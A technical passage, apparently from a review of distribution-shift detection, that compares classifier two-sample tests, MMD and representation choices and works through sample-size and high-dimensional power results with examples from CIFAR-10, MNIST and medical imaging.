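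Log-odds keep the size of each score as well as its rank. If both densities were known, the most powerful test would sum the logarithm of their ratio over the sample, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A classifier's odds, p̂/(1 − p̂), estimate that ratio up to a known constant. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, therefore average the log-odds over one sample and set the threshold by permutation, retraining the classifier each time. They argue that this test becomes the most powerful possible as the samples grow, but only if the estimated probabilities become accurate for all inputs at once, an assumption they call "somewhat strong and artificial". An overconfident classifier can also let a few probabilities near 0 or 1 dominate the average, so the AUC seems safer when the classifier is poorly calibrated.

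### How much accuracy loses against a direct test

Predicting which distribution each input came from seems harder than deciding whether the two distributions differ. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, an early version of the paper by Kim and colleagues, asked whether using a classifier reduces the test's power. They studied two Gaussian distributions in d dimensions with the same covariance matrix Σ and means that differ by a vector δ. The direct method is Hotelling's test, which measures the distance between the two sample means in units set by Σ. The classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which assigns each input to the sample mean that is nearer in those units.

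Kim and colleagues give the final result for known Σ, equal sample sizes, an even split, and a dimension that grows in proportion to n, the total number of points. When the difference in means is small, the approximate powers are

Hotelling: Φ(−z + nΔ²/√(32d))

LDA accuracy: Φ(−z + nΔ²/√(32πd)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, Δ² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is the squared distance between the means, and z is 1.645 at level 0.05. No test has better worst-case power than the first formula. The second depends on n, Δ and d in the same way, which makes LDA accuracy rate-optimal. Its signal is smaller by a constant factor of 1/√π ≈ 0.56, so it needs about 1.77 times as much data for the same power.

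This factor is the product of √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, which comes from splitting the data, and √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, which comes from counting only whether each answer is right or wrong. Cross-fitting addresses the first loss, and smoother statistics address the second. The factor stays the same when Σ is unknown and both methods replace it with the same simple substitute, such as the variances of the individual features. Accuracy becomes relatively more efficient when the distributions have heavier tails.

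For classifiers in general, Kim and colleagues prove only that the test's power approaches 1 if the classifier's true accuracy stays above 1/2 by a fixed margin. The 1.77 figure therefore can't be assumed to apply to a neural network on X-rays.

### Trained classifiers as trained kernels

A classifier test is a special case of MMD in which the kernel has one learned feature, k(x, y) = f(x)f(y). The MMD is then the absolute gap between the averages of f under P and Q. If f is 1 when the classifier predicts "deployment" and 0 otherwise, this gap is 2a − 1 for a classifier with accuracy a above 1/2. Using the log-odds as f gives a smoother kernel. In both cases, the classifier's output replaces the witness function, which MMD with a fixed kernel computes without training.

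The deep kernel of Liu and colleagues compares many learned features at once and is trained to maximise the test's power, whereas a classifier is usually trained to minimise prediction error. The deep kernel can also fall back on a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, which a classifier test lacks. When Bansal and colleagues rotated the boundary between their two normal distributions by 90 degrees, the classifier's scores had the same distribution in both samples, and the power fell to 5%, the same as the false alarm rate.

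### When to prefer a classifier to MMD

Kim and colleagues recommend a classifier when data are plentiful and highly structured, as images are, and the possible changes are hard to specify. They recommend a specialised test when data are scarce or have little structure and the user can say which change matters.

A recent comparison supports the second recommendation. Bansal and colleagues tested a generative model that reconstructs small galaxy images from distorted views, and gradually added a bias to it. They trained their classifiers on 2,000 correct and 2,000 model-generated examples. MMD-FUSE combines many kernels without training, so it could use the training and test data together. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs in which each test rejected the null hypothesis at level 0.05.

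| Strength of bias | Classifier accuracy | Classifier ranks | MMD-FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 28 | 50 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 76 | 92 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 24 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 28 |

The rank test also performed better than the accuracy test when the classifier was poor. At full bias, when the classifier's weights were a mixture of 20% trained and 80% random values, the accuracy test rejected in 40% of runs and the rank test in 74%. The comparison did not include a deep kernel, so it doesn't show that a trained classifier beats a trained kernel.

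MMD does better on simpler changes. Cai and colleagues compared tests on samples of 100 points in 100 dimensions. For a difference in means, MMD with a Gaussian kernel was among the best tests, and tests based on a classifier's accuracy were less powerful than tests based on log-odds from the same type of classifier. When only the correlations between features changed, a test based on log-odds from a support vector machine classifier beat MMD.

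Tests that don't need to split the data work better on small samples. Álvarez-Ayllón and colleagues compared an astronomical catalogue with a subset of objects that had a clear signal. As the samples grew, two tests that used all the data eventually missed few differences, while both classifier tests still missed many. For a few hundred inputs, MMD with several fixed kernels is probably a better choice than either a classifier or the deep kernel. It also avoids training a new classifier for every batch.

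Monitoring often compares a huge reference sample with a small new batch. With 100,000 old images and 500 new ones, a classifier that labels every image "reference" is right 99.5% of the time. Averaging the error rates of the two samples brings this classifier's score down to 50%, but the old images still dominate the training. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *From Imbalance to Evidence*, instead divide the large sample into blocks about the size of the small one. They train a classifier on each block together with the small sample, score all the classifiers on the same held-out data, and combine the p-values with a rule that allows for their dependence. In their simulations, this method usually had more power than competing tests when the sample sizes were very unequal.

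A powerful classifier may also detect irrelevant differences. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared real photographs with computer-generated ones pixel by pixel, their tests separated the two almost perfectly, even when the generated images looked realistic. The generated images contained a faint checkerboard pattern. To compare the pictures' content, they had to run the tests on features from a network trained on natural photographs.

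## Which representation of the data should be tested?

All the tests described so far can run on a representation, which is a shorter list of numbers that stands in for an image or a text. If P = Q, any fixed function of the inputs also has the same distribution in both samples, so a representation chosen in advance does not raise the false alarm rate. The choice does affect power, because a representation can concentrate the shift in a few numbers or discard it.

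### Why raw inputs make detection hard

A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose these were independent with standard normal distributions, and a shift moved the mean of one of them by 2. The average squared distance between a reference image and a deployment image would rise from 6,144 to 6,148, while individual squared distances would vary with a standard deviation of about 157. If distance were measured on the affected number alone, the average would rise from 2 to 6. A Gaussian kernel depends only on distance, so variation in the other 3,071 numbers nearly hides the shift.

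Separate KS tests on each pixel avoid this mixing, but with 1,000 images in each sample, the Bonferroni correction for 3,072 pixels raises the threshold for the KS statistic from 0.061 to 0.108. Natural changes also usually affect many pixels. A slight rotation of an object, for example, alters many pixels but may barely change the distribution of any single one.

Raw text has the further problem that it is not numeric. Converting it to word counts produces tens of thousands of features that are mostly zero, and two sentences with the same meaning may share no words. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for using language-model embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, usually so that similar inputs get similar lists.

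### The main options

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the reference data vary most and records each input's position along the first K of them. For CIFAR-10, 32 components keep roughly 80% of the variance. A random projection uses random directions instead. It requires no fitting and roughly preserves the distances between inputs. A sparse random projection sets most of the weights to zero to save computation.

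An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder φ compresses an input x to K numbers, and the decoder ψ reconstructs an approximation of the input from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖². An untrained autoencoder keeps its random initial weights, so its encoder is a random nonlinear projection.

The deployed classifier also provides a representation, without training another model. The test can use its softmax outputs, which are the probabilities it assigns to each class, or more crudely, only the predicted class. Zachary Lipton and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018 as black box shift detection and proved a theorem for the case of label shift.

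Finally, the user can take an embedding from a large pretrained network, typically from the layer just before the output. Renate's *Distribution Shift Detection*, the documentation of a software library for updating models, recommends this for images and text. In its example, removing the output layer of a pretrained image classifier leaves 512 numbers per photograph. An MMD detector then scores 1,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images at 0.54 and 1,000 blurred ones at 1.0, the maximum.

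### The comparison in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, to compare all of these except pretrained embeddings. They fitted the reductions on training images, used validation images as the reference sample and altered only the test images. PCA, the random projection and the autoencoders each produced 32 numbers per image. The comparison also included a domain classifier, which is another name for a classifier two-sample test.

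The ten simulated shifts were:

- random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100 (small, medium, large)
- small, medium or large combinations of rotation, translation and zoom, with rotations of 10, 40 or 90 degrees
- adversarial changes, which are pixel changes computed to mislead a classifier
- removal of some images of one class ("knock-out")
- a medium image change combined with knock-out
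- a medium image change in a sample containing only that one class

Most shifts came in three versions, affecting 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. Sample sizes ran from 10 to 10,000, except for MMD, which was limited to 1,000 because larger samples required too much computation. The table gives the share of shifts detected at level 0.05, averaged over both datasets, all shifts and five random splits of the data. "Separate" means one KS test per number with a Bonferroni correction, except in the last two rows, where it means a single chi-squared or binomial test.

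| Representation | Separate, 100 images | Separate, 1,000 | Separate, 10,000 | MMD, 100 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| PCA | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Random projection | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Trained autoencoder | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Softmax outputs | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
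| Predicted class only | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Domain classifier | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 | – | – |

Separate tests on the softmax outputs did best overall. Keeping only the predicted class more than halved the number of detections at 100 images, because it ignores changes in confidence. The domain classifier was weak with small samples, which is unsurprising because, at 100 images, it has to train a deep network on only half of them.

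Tests on raw pixels did poorly only when there were few images. With 10 images, separate tests on each pixel detected 3% of shifts, compared with 19% for tests on the softmax outputs. Pixels did as well as PCA with 1,000 images and better than PCA with 10,000.

The representation and the test have to be chosen together. The softmax outputs were the best representation for separate tests but the worst for MMD at 1,000 images. A likely reason is that a confident classifier puts most of its probabilities very close to 0 or 1. If typical confidence falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the KS statistic can change a great deal, because it depends only on the order of the values. The distances between outputs, which MMD depends on, hardly change.

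### Averages over easy and nearly invisible shifts

The detection rate of 0.79 with 10,000 images is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty. The next table, also from Rabanser and colleagues, breaks it down for the best representation under each kind of test. Each rate comes from about 30 runs (two datasets, three fractions and five splits), so differences of ten percentage points may be due to chance.

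| Shift | Softmax, separate, 100 images | Softmax, separate, 10,000 | Untrained autoencoder, MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Medium noise | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Large noise | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small image change | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Medium image change | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Large image change | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Adversarial | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
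| Knock-out | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Medium image change and knock-out | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| One class only, medium image change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rate for small noise is hardly above the 5% expected from false alarms. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, nobody would see noise with a standard deviation of 1. Leaving out the small and medium noise would raise the softmax average at 10,000 images from 0.79 to about 0.94.

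A fixed sample size limits every method, as the knock-out shift shows. This shift removes a tenth, half or all of the images of one class. Removing a tenth lowers the class's share of the data from about 10% to 9.1%. Even with a perfect classifier and 10,000 images on each side, ten KS tests corrected for multiple testing can only detect a gap of about 2.4 percentage points or more. Removing half or all of the class produces a gap of about five or ten points, so the tests should detect two of the three versions, which fits the observed detection rate of 0.70.

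The share of affected images matters for the same reason. With 100 images, the softmax tests detected 25% of shifts that affected a tenth of the images and 64% of those that affected every image. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* repeated the noise experiment and found the same difficulty.

### Two detections that did no harm

COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects, each seen from many angles. Rabanser and colleagues put the views from 0 to 175 degrees in the reference sample and those from 180 to 355 degrees in the deployment sample. The tests detected the difference, and they did not reject when the team shuffled the angles at random. But the object classifier was no less accurate on the deployment views, so a monitor that triggered retraining after every rejection would have done so needlessly.

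The second case was unplanned. Many users treat MNIST's standard division into training and test images as random, but the tests rejected P = Q on it. Many of the images that the domain classifier assigned most confidently to the test set were sixes. Sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A KS comparison of the sixes' pixels gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Anyone who used the standard division as a "no shift" control would have wrongly counted this rejection as a false alarm.

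To judge whether a shift was harmful, they obtained correct labels for the images that looked most like deployment data and measured the deployed classifier's accuracy on them. The sixes were harmless. This check needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images, but someone still has to supply them. Accuracy on the most unusual images may also be much lower than on the whole sample.

### Every reduction has blind spots

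A reduction maps some different inputs to the same representation. If a shift only moves probability between inputs that share a representation, no test on the reduced data can detect it, however large the sample. Suppose a hospital has two scanners and a classifier that outputs 0.1 for every healthy patient and 0.9 for every ill one. The table shows the mix of images before deployment and after three possible shifts.

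| Kind of image | Output | Reference | Old scanner retired | Illness doubles | Ill patients all sent to new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner, healthy | 0.1 | 45% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| Old scanner, ill | 0.9 | 5% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| New scanner, healthy | 0.1 | 45% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| New scanner, ill | 0.9 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Retiring the old scanner leaves the outputs at 90% low and 10% high, as before, so a test on the outputs rejects no more often than its false alarm rate. A test on a representation that records only the scanner would detect this shift but miss the doubling of illness. The last shift changes neither the share of each scanner nor the share of ill patients, so both tests would miss it. Detecting it requires a joint test, such as MMD, on a representation that records both scanner and illness.

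PCA can also miss shifts because it drops the directions in which reference images vary least, and those can be the most sensitive ones. A shift of 3 units is easy to detect in a component whose standard deviation is 1 and much harder in one whose standard deviation is 10. If a faulty sensor adds a faint pattern unlike anything in the reference data, PCA may remove that pattern before the test is run.

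Rabanser and colleagues conceded that such failures are easy to construct and that their method does not defend against worst-case attacks. They speculated that the failures would be very unlikely unless an adversary arranged them, but later results on medical images suggest that this was too optimistic.

### When to test the model's own outputs

Roschewitz and colleagues compared KS tests on a classifier's softmax outputs with MMD tests on image features. When the share of ill patients changed, tests on the outputs did best, while feature-based tests detected on average fewer than half of the shifts, even with 1,000 images. This makes sense because the classifier is trained to separate ill patients from healthy ones.

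For changes unrelated to the diagnosis, the ranking reversed. When the proportion of women among the chest X-ray patients changed, tests on the outputs detected less than 5% of the shifts, no better than chance. With 250 mammography examinations, tests on the outputs detected 25% of scanner changes. Tests on features detected at least 80%, except when the features came from a network with random weights. *Failing Loudly* probably favoured the outputs because most of its shifts, such as large rotations, disturb a classifier directly.

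An encoder trained with labels learns what helps to predict those labels and can discard the rest. In one X-ray collection, tests using the diagnostic model's own features did not detect a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25%, and neither did tests using features from a network trained to name objects in photographs. Tests using encoders trained without labels detected 85% of the changes in sex ratio with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. An encoder trained only on everyday photographs sometimes worked better than one trained on medical images, so a hospital may not need to train its own.

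Roschewitz and colleagues recommend running both tests. For a model with C classes, their combined detector applies a Bonferroni correction to C + 1 p-values, one for each output and one for MMD on features from an encoder trained without labels. For two classes, the extra p-value lowers the threshold for each test only from 0.025 to 0.017. With 1,000 images, the combined detector caught nearly every type of shift more than 80% of the time. Its false alarm rate rose somewhat above 5% on mammograms, which they traced to the outputs.

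The outputs can also help to interpret a shift detected in the features. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, applied a pretrained tumour classifier to tissue images from two new hospitals. MMD on the classifier's embeddings was about 25 times its normal level at both hospitals. At one, the classifier's AUC fell by about 0.25 and its predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5. At the other, the AUC rose slightly and the probabilities stayed well separated. Another measure, the Mahalanobis distance, was about twice as large at the hospital where the AUC rose as at the one where it fell.

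A team that cares only about its classifier's behaviour may be content to test the outputs, since many irrelevant changes in the data don't affect them. The risk is that a classifier can become less accurate without becoming less confident or changing its mix of predictions.

### Embeddings from large pretrained models

Most work from 2025 and 2026 assumes a pretrained embedding, although the choice of encoder still determines which shifts are easy to detect. For example, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests features from just before the classification layer.

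Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained two encoders with the same architecture on the same ten million images, one with CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, and the other with DINO, which learns from images alone. The two encoders classified everyday objects about equally well. But CLIP gave similar embeddings to images with the same kind of object or the same written text, while DINO's embeddings depended more on colour and style. The experiment included no two-sample tests, but it suggests that CLIP embeddings are suited to detecting changes in what the pictures show, and DINO embeddings to detecting changes in how they look.

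CLIP can also miss visible differences between images. *un²CLIP* (2025) uses a benchmark of 135 image pairs that are close together in CLIP's embedding but far apart in that of DINOv2, a later version of DINO. The differences are of nine kinds, including the direction an object faces, the number of objects and the camera's viewpoint. The pairs were chosen to defeat CLIP, so they don't show how often it misses such differences. Still, relying on CLIP alone is risky if the expected shift is a camera mounted the wrong way round.

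**Larger encoders are not always more sensitive to shift.** *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) compared two collections of breast tissue images using six encoders and the Fréchet distance, which fits a normal distribution to each set of embeddings and compares the means and covariances. The distance between two halves of the same collection ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 depending on the encoder, so a raw value can't be interpreted without a baseline. The distance between the two collections was 16 to 17 times this baseline for three encoders and 7 to 8 times for the other three, which were the larger models, trained on hundreds of millions of images or more. Training on varied data may make an encoder less sensitive to differences between laboratories, which helps diagnosis but weakens a shift detector. All six encoders still registered the difference with 25,000 images from each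 collection, but the gap in sensitivity would matter more with a few hundred.

A test can also miss a shift because of the unit it compares. Pathology slides, for example, are so large that software cuts them into small tiles. Bhat and colleagues built two sets of slides with the same overall mix of tiles but distributed the tiles differently among the slides. A distance between the pooled tiles cannot reflect that difference. When they used an encoder that summarises each whole slide, the distance rose about 320-fold.

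For text, an embedding can represent a model's answers as well as its inputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) monitors language models that a provider might change without notice. It collects answers to a fixed set of prompts at different times and embeds them. For each prompt, it computes the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between old and new answers minus the average distances within each group. It then sums these distances over the prompts and runs a permutation test that shuffles answers only within a prompt, since answers to different prompts are not exchangeable. Because the prompts stay the same, a rejection points to a change in the model rather than in what users ask.

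Privacy rules may prevent a company from storing raw text. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a service with hundreds of millions of users that monitors structured attributes of each query instead. These attributes are easier to interpret than an embedding, but a change that affects none of them will go unnoticed.

### Testing an embedding still requires a statistic

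Even with a good embedding, a test that compares only means and covariances can miss a shift. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, gives a two-dimensional example. Points spread evenly over all directions, at distances from the centre that are uniform between 0.295 and 1, form a ring. After rescaling, the ring has the same mean, covariance and fourth-order moments as a filled disc, so no test on those quantities can distinguish the two.

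A Gaussian kernel can detect a hole in the data if its width suits the size of the hole. In experiments with text embeddings, Kaleche found the best width was close to the spatial scale of the change, with a median ratio of 1.12 over 26 measurements. When an adversary altered the data while keeping the mean, covariance, local density and kurtosis (a fourth-order moment) near their reference values, only MMD with a matched width detected the change.

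Yang, in *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, linked embeddings within a given distance of each other, gradually increased that distance, and recorded when separate clusters merged. When a change rearranged the embeddings without moving their centre, this method separated shifted from unshifted batches with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.78 for MMD. Older methods did better when only the mix of subtopics changed, and none of the methods worked well for changes in writing style.

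Kaleche's results were less favourable to such topological methods. The methods failed against the adversary, and where they worked, kurtosis worked at least as well with less than a hundredth of the computation. The two studies used different shifts and statistics, so they don't settle how useful these methods are. Trying several kernel widths is a first step that takes less computation.

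## How many samples does detection need?

The number of samples needed depends on the test, the size of the shift, the share of the data it affects and the number of dimensions. It is easiest to calculate for the classifier test, because a single number, the classifier's accuracy, summarises the shift.

### From accuracy to sample size

Lopez-Paz and Oquab approximate the power of the accuracy test on N held-out points as

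Φ((ε√N − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function as before, ε is the trained classifier's true accuracy minus 1/2, and z is 1.645 at level 0.05. A power of 0.8 requires the expression inside Φ to equal 0.84. Solving for N gives

N = ((0.82 + 0.84 · √(1/4 − ε²)) / ε)².

| True accuracy | Held-out points, both samples together | Total with an even split for training |
|---|---|---|
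| 70% | 37 | 74 |
| 60% | 153 | 306 |
| 55% | 617 | 1,234 |
| 51% | 15,455 | 30,910 |

For small ε, N is close to 1.55/ε², so halving the classifier's advantage over chance quadruples the held-out data it needs.

The classifier also needs training data, and the last column assumes that half the data are enough to train it to the stated accuracy. Reaching that accuracy is often the harder part. A network trained on 600 X-rays may reach 55%, while the same network trained on 6,000 would reach 60% and need only a quarter as many held-out images. The formula doesn't predict a classifier's accuracy, so it is mainly useful for estimating the required sample size from the accuracy in a pilot run.

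### When only part of the data has shifted

Suppose a fraction δ of deployment inputs comes from a new distribution R and the rest still comes from P, so that Q = (1 − δ)P + δR. The average of any function then moves only δ times as far as it would if every input had shifted. The best classifier's advantage over chance shrinks by the same factor, so the accuracy test needs 1/δ² times as many held-out points. If shifted images can always be told apart from images drawn from P, the best accuracy is 1/2 + δ/2, and the accuracies in the table correspond to shifts that affect 40%, 20%, 10% and 2% of the deployment images.

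The last of these figures is large partly because of the binomial threshold. Suppose the shift is 2% and the classifier labels only unmistakable images "deployment". If the test sets its threshold by shuffling the held-out labels, five such images are enough to reject the hypothesis of no shift, because random labels would place all five in the deployment sample only about 3% of the time. About 340 held-out images from each sample give an 80% chance of including five. That is roughly 680 points instead of 15,455, and the number grows as 1/δ rather than 1/δ². This advantage disappears when the shifted inputs overlap with ordinary ones. The classifier also has to learn to recognize shifted images, and 340 training images from deployment would contain only about seven of them.

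For MMD, the distance between the mean embeddings of P and Q is proportional to δ, so MMD² is proportional to δ². The number of points needed in each sample, n, depends on how fast the noise in the estimate of MMD² shrinks. When P = Q, the noise in the quadratic-time estimate shrinks as 1/n, so n has to grow as 1/δ². The noise in the linear-time estimate shrinks only as 1/√n, so n has to grow as 1/δ⁴.

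Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, give explicit formulas for one kind of shift. The data have d independent features with equal variance, and the two means lie Ψ standard deviations apart. For small shifts and large d, the powers are approximately

quadratic-time MMD: Φ(nΨ²/√(8d) − z)

linear-time MMD: Φ(√n · Ψ²/√(8d) − z).

At level 0.05 and power 0.8, the quadratic-time test therefore needs about 7√d/Ψ² points in each sample, and the linear-time test needs about 49d/Ψ⁴. If only a fraction δ of the inputs shifts, δΨ replaces Ψ. The table gives the sample sizes for d = 100 and Ψ = 1.

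| Share of inputs shifted | Quadratic-time MMD, points per sample | Linear-time MMD, points per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 4,900 |
| 50% | 280 | 79,000 |
| 10% | 7,000 | 49 million |

These figures are approximate (the full formula gives 78 rather than 70 for the first entry), but the contrast is far too large for the error to matter. The linear-time test uses less computation per point but is a poor choice for detecting a shift that affects a tenth of the traffic.

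The noise experiment in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* fits the 1/δ² rule reasonably well. The KS tests needed 50 images when every image was noisy and 200 when half were. For one noisy image in ten, the rule predicts 5,000, which is consistent with the earlier finding that 1,000 were too few and 10,000 were enough. MMD with a Gaussian kernel needed 1,000 images even when all were noisy, and its median p-value stayed near 0.4 when only one in ten was.

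### Estimating MMD and testing whether it is zero

Gretton and colleagues proved that the error of the MMD² estimate shrinks as 1/√n, regardless of the dimension. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) argues that many readers were wrong to infer from this that the test itself works well in high dimensions.

The mistake comes from a familiar problem in which it would be sound. Estimating the mean of a Gaussian is harder than deciding whether that mean is zero, so a good estimator implies a good test. With MMD the relation reverses, because the quantity to be estimated shrinks as the dimension grows. For two Gaussians whose means are Ψ standard deviations apart, and a kernel width set by the median heuristic, Reddi and colleagues derive

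MMD² ≈ Ψ² / (e(d + 2)),

where e is about 2.718. With Ψ = 1, MMD² is about 0.03 in 10 dimensions and 0.0004 in 1,000. An estimator that always returned zero would be very accurate in 1,000 dimensions and would never detect anything.

The noise in the MMD² estimate also shrinks as dimension grows, but more slowly than the signal. In the setting of Ramdas and colleagues, the signal falls as 1/d and the noise as 1/√d, so the quadratic-time test needs data in proportion to √d. The linear-time test needs more, in proportion to d. Ramdas, Reddi and Póczós (2014), in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, had already shown that this test's power approaches 1 at a constant signal-to-noise ratio if the sample size grows faster than the dimension.

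### Fair alternatives

Earlier simulations disagreed about whether power falls as dimension grows, and Reddi and colleagues trace the disagreement to how the simulations set the difference in means, a choice that nobody had justified. Let P be a Gaussian centred at the origin and let Q have the same shape with a different mean. If the mean of Q is 1 in one dimension, it could be either (1, 0, ..., 0) or (1, 1, ..., 1) in d dimensions. Gretton and colleagues used (1, 1, ..., 1) in one experiment and found that dimension barely affected power. A later paper by an overlapping team used (1, 0, ..., 0), and power fell quickly as dimension grew.

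Reddi and colleagues propose choosing alternatives so that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between P and Q stays constant as d grows. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two densities over draws from one of the distributions, and it limits how well any test can separate them. For unit-variance Gaussians, it equals half the squared distance between the means. Shifting the mean by (1, 0, ..., 0) is therefore a "fair alternative", because the divergence is 1/2 for every d, whereas shifting it by (1, 1, ..., 1) gives a divergence of d/2. In 100 dimensions, the second shift puts the means ten standard deviations apart, and a few points would be enough to separate the distributions.

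Power against fair alternatives fell as dimension grew in all of their MMD simulations, at every kernel width they tried. The median heuristic gave the most power for Gaussians that differed in their means, but not when P and Q were products of Laplace distributions and the kernel was also Laplace. In that case the heuristic picked a width of order √d, while widths of order d or d² gave more power. By their calculation, this is because MMD² in this example shrinks exponentially with d at the median width, but only as 1/d at a width of order d. The heuristic is a sensible default for a shift in the mean of roughly Gaussian features, but it can fail badly elsewhere.

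Holding the KL divergence constant is a convention that may not match a real shift. A new scanner may change thousands of pixels at once, which is closer to a shift of (1, 1, ..., 1). The number of pixels is also a poor measure of dimension. Ramdas and colleagues assume in their formulas that the data vary by comparable amounts in many directions, but 32 principal components hold roughly 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The formulas therefore can't be expected to give a usable answer for photographs with d = 3,072.

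### What no test can do

Ramdas and colleagues prove that no test can avoid the factor of √d, at least for Gaussians with independent features of equal variance and a shift of the mean in an unknown direction. In that setting, the best possible worst-case power matches that of quadratic-time MMD, including the constants. The factor arises because the direction is unknown. A team that knew which feature would move could test that feature alone and detect a shift of one standard deviation with about 13 points per sample, regardless of d. MMD on all the features needs roughly 70 points per sample when d is 100 and 700 when d is 10,000.

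The earlier example of an archive of 10,000 images showed that no test has power against every alternative at a fixed sample size. A simpler example is a shift that affects only a small fraction of inputs. If a fraction 1/(100n) of deployment inputs is shifted, a sample of n contains no shifted input with probability 0.99, so the test's power can exceed its false alarm rate by at most one percentage point, however different the shifted inputs are. A claim that "500 images are enough" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the shift to be detected.

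Minimax theory therefore rules out detecting shifts below some size, and the effect of dimension on the data needed depends on how that size is measured. The optimal rate given earlier for MMD is the same in every dimension. For the L² distance, Hagrass and Sriperumbudur give an optimal rate under which halving the distance multiplies the data needed by 4^(1 + d/(4s)), where s is again the smoothness of the difference between the densities. With s = 1, the factor is about 6 in one dimension, 64 in eight and 260,000 in 32. The MMD rate looks independent of dimension only because a given L² distance may correspond to a tiny MMD.

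### Which differences a small sample can reveal

Later work has examined which differences kernel tests detect in high dimensions. There, the squared distances between points lie close to a common value, provided the features are not too strongly dependent. A smooth kernel is nearly linear over this narrow range, so to a first approximation the MMD estimate depends only on squared distances, which reflect the means and the total variance. The kernel's curvature carries information about covariances and finer features, but it contributes much less and can't be distinguished from noise in a small sample.

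Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, proved that if the dimension grows while the sample size stays fixed, a test based on the energy distance, a close relative of MMD, detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. It would miss a shift in which the features became correlated but each kept the same mean and variance.

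Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, worked out the cases between that extreme and the classical one of unlimited data. Their results cover kernels that depend only on distance and whose widths are of the same order as the median heuristic's. The table shows their rates applied to a 32-number representation and to raw CIFAR-10 pixels.

| If the total sample size grows more slowly than | MMD mainly detects differences in | Value at d = 32 | Value at d = 3,072 |
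|---|---|---|---|
| d^0.5 | means and total variance | 6 | 55 |
| d^1.5 | means and covariances | 180 | 170,000 |
| d^3.5 | the first four moments | 185,000 | 1.6 × 10¹² |

The last two columns show only orders of magnitude because the rates have unknown constants. The rates also assume that the data are linear combinations of independent noise terms, which images are not. Still, they give a reason not to rely on the characteristic-kernel guarantee for raw pixels. Under that guarantee, MMD will detect any difference given enough samples, but detecting a difference in the fourth moment of 3,072 features may take more images than anyone will ever collect.

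One response is to reduce the number of dimensions in the representation. Chakraborty and Zhang instead split the features into small groups and build the distance between two points from the distances within each group. The resulting test can detect any difference in the distribution of a group, and its computation grows only linearly with the dimension. The choice of groups matters because changes in how features from separate groups vary together remain hard to detect.

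### When the sample is too large

Large online services have the opposite problem. With a million held-out points, a classifier accuracy of 50.1% is enough to reject P = Q. By the power formula, if one input in 400 changed and the classifier could always recognize the changed inputs, the test would detect the shift 80% of the time. Two samples from different weeks almost always differ by that much. *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing* (2025) calls this the "vanishing p-value problem" and concludes that it makes hypothesis testing "worthless for many big data applications".

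That seems too strong. The test correctly answers a question that nobody running a large service needs to ask, and the remedy is to ask a different one. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* distinguishes two alternatives to the usual null hypothesis. Both use a distance D between P and Q and a margin θ, the largest difference that the user is willing to ignore:

- A robust test takes D ≤ θ as its null hypothesis, and a rejection is evidence that the shift exceeds the margin.
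- An equivalence test takes D ≥ θ as its null hypothesis, and a rejection is evidence that the two distributions are close.

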